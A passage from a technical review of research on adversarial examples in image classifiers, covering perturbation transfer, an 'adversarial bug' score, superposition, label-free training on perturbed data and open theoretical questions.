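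They also tested the networks on images altered by blurring, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The standard network's balanced accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. Networks trained on perturbations generally fell similarly, to only slightly above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST. An adversarially trained network started lower on PathMNIST, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. So the patterns that pass from one network to the next seem to predict the diagnosis mainly in images processed like the training set.

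The study extends perturbation learning to data that is very different from photographs of animals and vehicles and has up to 11 classes. It provides less evidence about different networks, because the source and the learner shared one architecture. Mouton and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the two networks gave the same answer, so they don't test prediction agreement directly.

### Attacks that other networks notice

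Crawford and colleagues found that new networks learn the true classes from ordinary PGD perturbations but almost nothing from Nakkiran's. They then built a score to measure how often ordinary attacks resemble Nakkiran's without training a new classifier each time.

1. Attack one network until it gives a picture the wrong label.
2. Show the clean and the perturbed picture to four other networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights, and average their class probabilities for each picture.
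3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical.
4. Divide by the typical distance between clean pictures of the original class and clean pictures of the class that the attack produced.

Suppose a perturbation that causes a frog to be classified as a horse moves the four networks' average by 0.04, and clean frogs and horses are typically 0.8 apart. The score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the perturbation had little effect on the other networks. A score of 1 would mean that it affected them as much as replacing the frog with a real horse. Crawford and colleagues call perturbations with scores near zero "adversarial bugs".

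The study applied PGD with an L∞ budget to three ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255, and one was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Training | Attack budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
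| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

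With ordinary training, most of the weakest successful attacks are bugs in this sense, but almost none of the strongest are. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a pattern the networks share, and that gradient attacks tend to change the shared patterns once the perturbation budget is large enough.

They also conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs. The last column alone doesn't show this, because it counts only successful attacks. Multiplying it by the accuracy lost to the attack gives a rough share of all test pictures instead. This share peaks at about 36% for the ordinary network, at a budget of 3/255. For the adversarially trained network, it is about 10% at 8/255 and peaks at about 18% at 16/255. So on CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems to roughly halve the peak and move it to larger budgets, but it doesn't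 remove the weakness.

SAM reduced the share of bugs at small budgets. Crawford and colleagues tested whether it also made the shared patterns more robust by measuring the smallest perturbation that changed those patterns enough to fool the network. Its average L2 size was 0.38 for both the ordinary and the SAM network and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. They conclude that SAM protects against bugs without changing which patterns the network uses. They also found that the target label's loss forms a much narrower dip around a bug than around other adversarial examples, which may explain why a method aimed at sharpness helps.

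The figure of 0.38 is also consistent with the original experiment, where the L2 budget of 0.5 would be enough to change the shared patterns in an average image.

Crawford and colleagues found similar evidence when they randomly flipped perturbed images and slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured them, as in training. Ordinary PGD images with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

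The score depends on the assumption that networks trained in the same way rely on the same patterns in the data. If they also share quirks unrelated to the classes, the score counts those quirks as data features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when training runs differ a lot. They checked the score against perturbations from Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to leave the other networks' predictions unchanged. Sorting ordinary PGD images by score and training a new classifier on each group would be a more direct check.

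A perturbation can also contain a class pattern even if its score is low. A very small change in a useful direction hardly affects any single prediction, but a new classifier can still learn from thousands of such changes. Both proofs rely on this accumulation, and the first covers only very small perturbations. The study therefore shows that an attack's strength affects what it exploits, but it doesn't contradict the proofs' claim about weak perturbations.

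### Interference inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, investigate superposition as a possible cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The features therefore interfere, and activating one also slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that it adds up.

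The first tests of this used small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. If the 100 feature directions all have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, any two typically overlap by about 0.2. An attack spread over all 100 inputs then moves the internal reading of one feature √5 (about 2.2) times as far as an attack of the same length on that feature alone.

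Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks and varied how many input features were active at once, from all of them to 10%. Sparser inputs led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. Vulnerability fell, however, in a range where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a direct comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

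They couldn't control superposition in a real image network, so they compared ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to different degrees of robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's internal activity from a few entries in a large dictionary, and found that the activity of the more robust networks was easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

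Under the feature hypothesis, a robust network has learned to ignore fragile patterns, so it may have fewer features to store. Dropping those features would then reduce its superposition. The ImageNet comparison can't distinguish this explanation from one in which lower superposition causes the robustness.

Gorton and Lewis also say that superposition can explain perturbation learning. They suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they don't train a second classifier on wrong labels. The small network allows a rough check of the idea, because the most efficient attack on one feature's reading has a weight of 1 on that feature and about 0.2, positive or negative, on each of the others. The network uses these same weights for that reading, before its final ReLU. A learner that recovered them from many perturbations would therefore copy the first network's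 rule, including its interference. The rule works on clean inputs because few features are active at once.

So the two accounts don't have to conflict. In this calculation, the perturbation contains the target feature, as the feature hypothesis requires, but most of its length comes from other features that share dimensions with the target. The accounts do disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by the data and the allowed perturbations, independently of any network. According to the superposition account, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

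*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested that idea on a small network that decides which of several classes has the most evidence in its input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes without overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps.

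They also varied which inputs tended to be active together and measured how often an attack on one network fooled another with different starting weights. 5% of attacks transferred when inputs were independent, and 33% when inputs were active in pairs. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. So even in this account, which starts from the network, whether networks share weaknesses depends on the data distribution.

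The pattern also appeared in vision transformers, though less clearly when the networks had more dimensions for representing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues measured how strongly each attack pushed towards classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the push they predicted from overlaps in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't always the cause, and present their account as a complement to the feature hypothesis.

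The link between robustness and superposition may also be less consistent than Gorton and Lewis found. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for a network of that size, but can increase the number of features when the network has spare capacity.

These studies examine the source network, which is very simple in the proofs. They measure vulnerability and transfer but do not test what a new network learns from wrong labels, which is the other half of perturbation learning.

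### Learning without class labels

In both proofs, the standard classifier and the new one learn from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile patterns are still useful to a network trained for another purpose. They used three methods that don't need labels:

- **contrastive learning**, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture
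- **masked image modelling**, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts of a picture
- **diffusion**, which teaches it to remove added noise

They built their main training data much as Springer and colleagues built their test pictures. They altered each randomly chosen picture so that a classifier's internal response to it matched the response to another picture, and gave it the other picture's label. For the non-robust set, they used a standard classifier and limited the changes to an L2 norm of 0.5. For the robust set, they used an adversarially trained classifier and didn't limit the size of the changes. After training a network on one of these sets, they trained a linear layer on its internal features to predict the labels and tested it on clean pictures.

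Each score is a method's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion. The robust set scored 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion.

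Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not "real" features. The figures support the first claim better than the second. The feature hypothesis requires only that the patterns help to classify clean images, which they still do under supervised training. Li and colleagues apply a stricter standard by requiring a pattern to be useful for every training objective.

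Some objectives would miss these patterns simply because the patterns are faint. A perturbation with L2 norm 0.5 accounts for about 0.13% of the squared variation in a typical CIFAR-10 image, so representing it would barely reduce the loss of a network trained to fill in missing pixels. Such a network will mostly learn the visible content, which doesn't predict the labels in this dataset, so its features will give the linear layer little information about them.

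Attacks also transferred poorly between kinds of training. In one test on CIFAR-10, an attack on a contrastive network's own training objective lowered its classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues instead used a simpler objective that pushed the network's response away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They acknowledge that some of the poor transfer therefore came from details of the attack.

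They also computed perturbations from networks trained without labels. In one test, they altered Gaussian noise until a contrastive network responded to it as it did to a CIFAR-10 photograph. A new contrastive network trained on the altered noise reached 60.0% accuracy on clean photographs, while a supervised network trained on it reached 18.7%.

The noise test of Kumano and colleagues failed on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues' result suggests that noise can hold patterns that help a network recognise photographs, at least under some kinds of training. Kumano and colleagues pushed each noise image towards a class, whereas Li and colleagues matched it to the network's whole response to a particular photograph, which can carry much more information than a class name.

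Later work has questioned another of their conclusions. Networks trained normally on the robust set were much easier to fool than adversarially trained ones, and Li and colleagues suggested that robust features might not be enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 2.0% for a network trained on their robust set and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. But only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.10, so most changed patterns that similar networks share.

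Crawford and colleagues therefore think the network relearned non-robust features from a dataset meant to exclude them. This fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that robust and non-robust features overlap.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied fragile patterns in unattacked images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one on ImageNet's validation set. Only the robust network was right on 4.28% of the images, and only the standard network was right on 10.00%. Removing fine detail from the images that only the robust network got right let the standard network classify 31.8% of them correctly. This suggests that fragile patterns sometimes point to the wrong class even in clean images. However, some recovery is likely after any small change, because the standard network had misclassified every image in this group.

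When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail from these pictures onto others, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail's effect seems to depend on the picture it came from. The detail wasn't an adversarial perturbation, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to doubt that deep networks respond to a single shared direction like the one in the proof for nearly orthogonal data.

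### Theory for networks that learn features

No published proof appears to cover perturbation learning in deep networks, and Kumano and colleagues' wide-network theorem still seems to be the most general result. Theorists have begun to analyse networks whose features change during training, but mainly to understand how networks become robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues for analysing such networks partly because Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks remain vulnerable to attack under lazy training.

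For perturbation learning, such an analysis would have to describe which features the standard classifier develops and how an attack changes them in an image. It would then have to show that a second network, starting from different weights, develops features that respond to the same changes.
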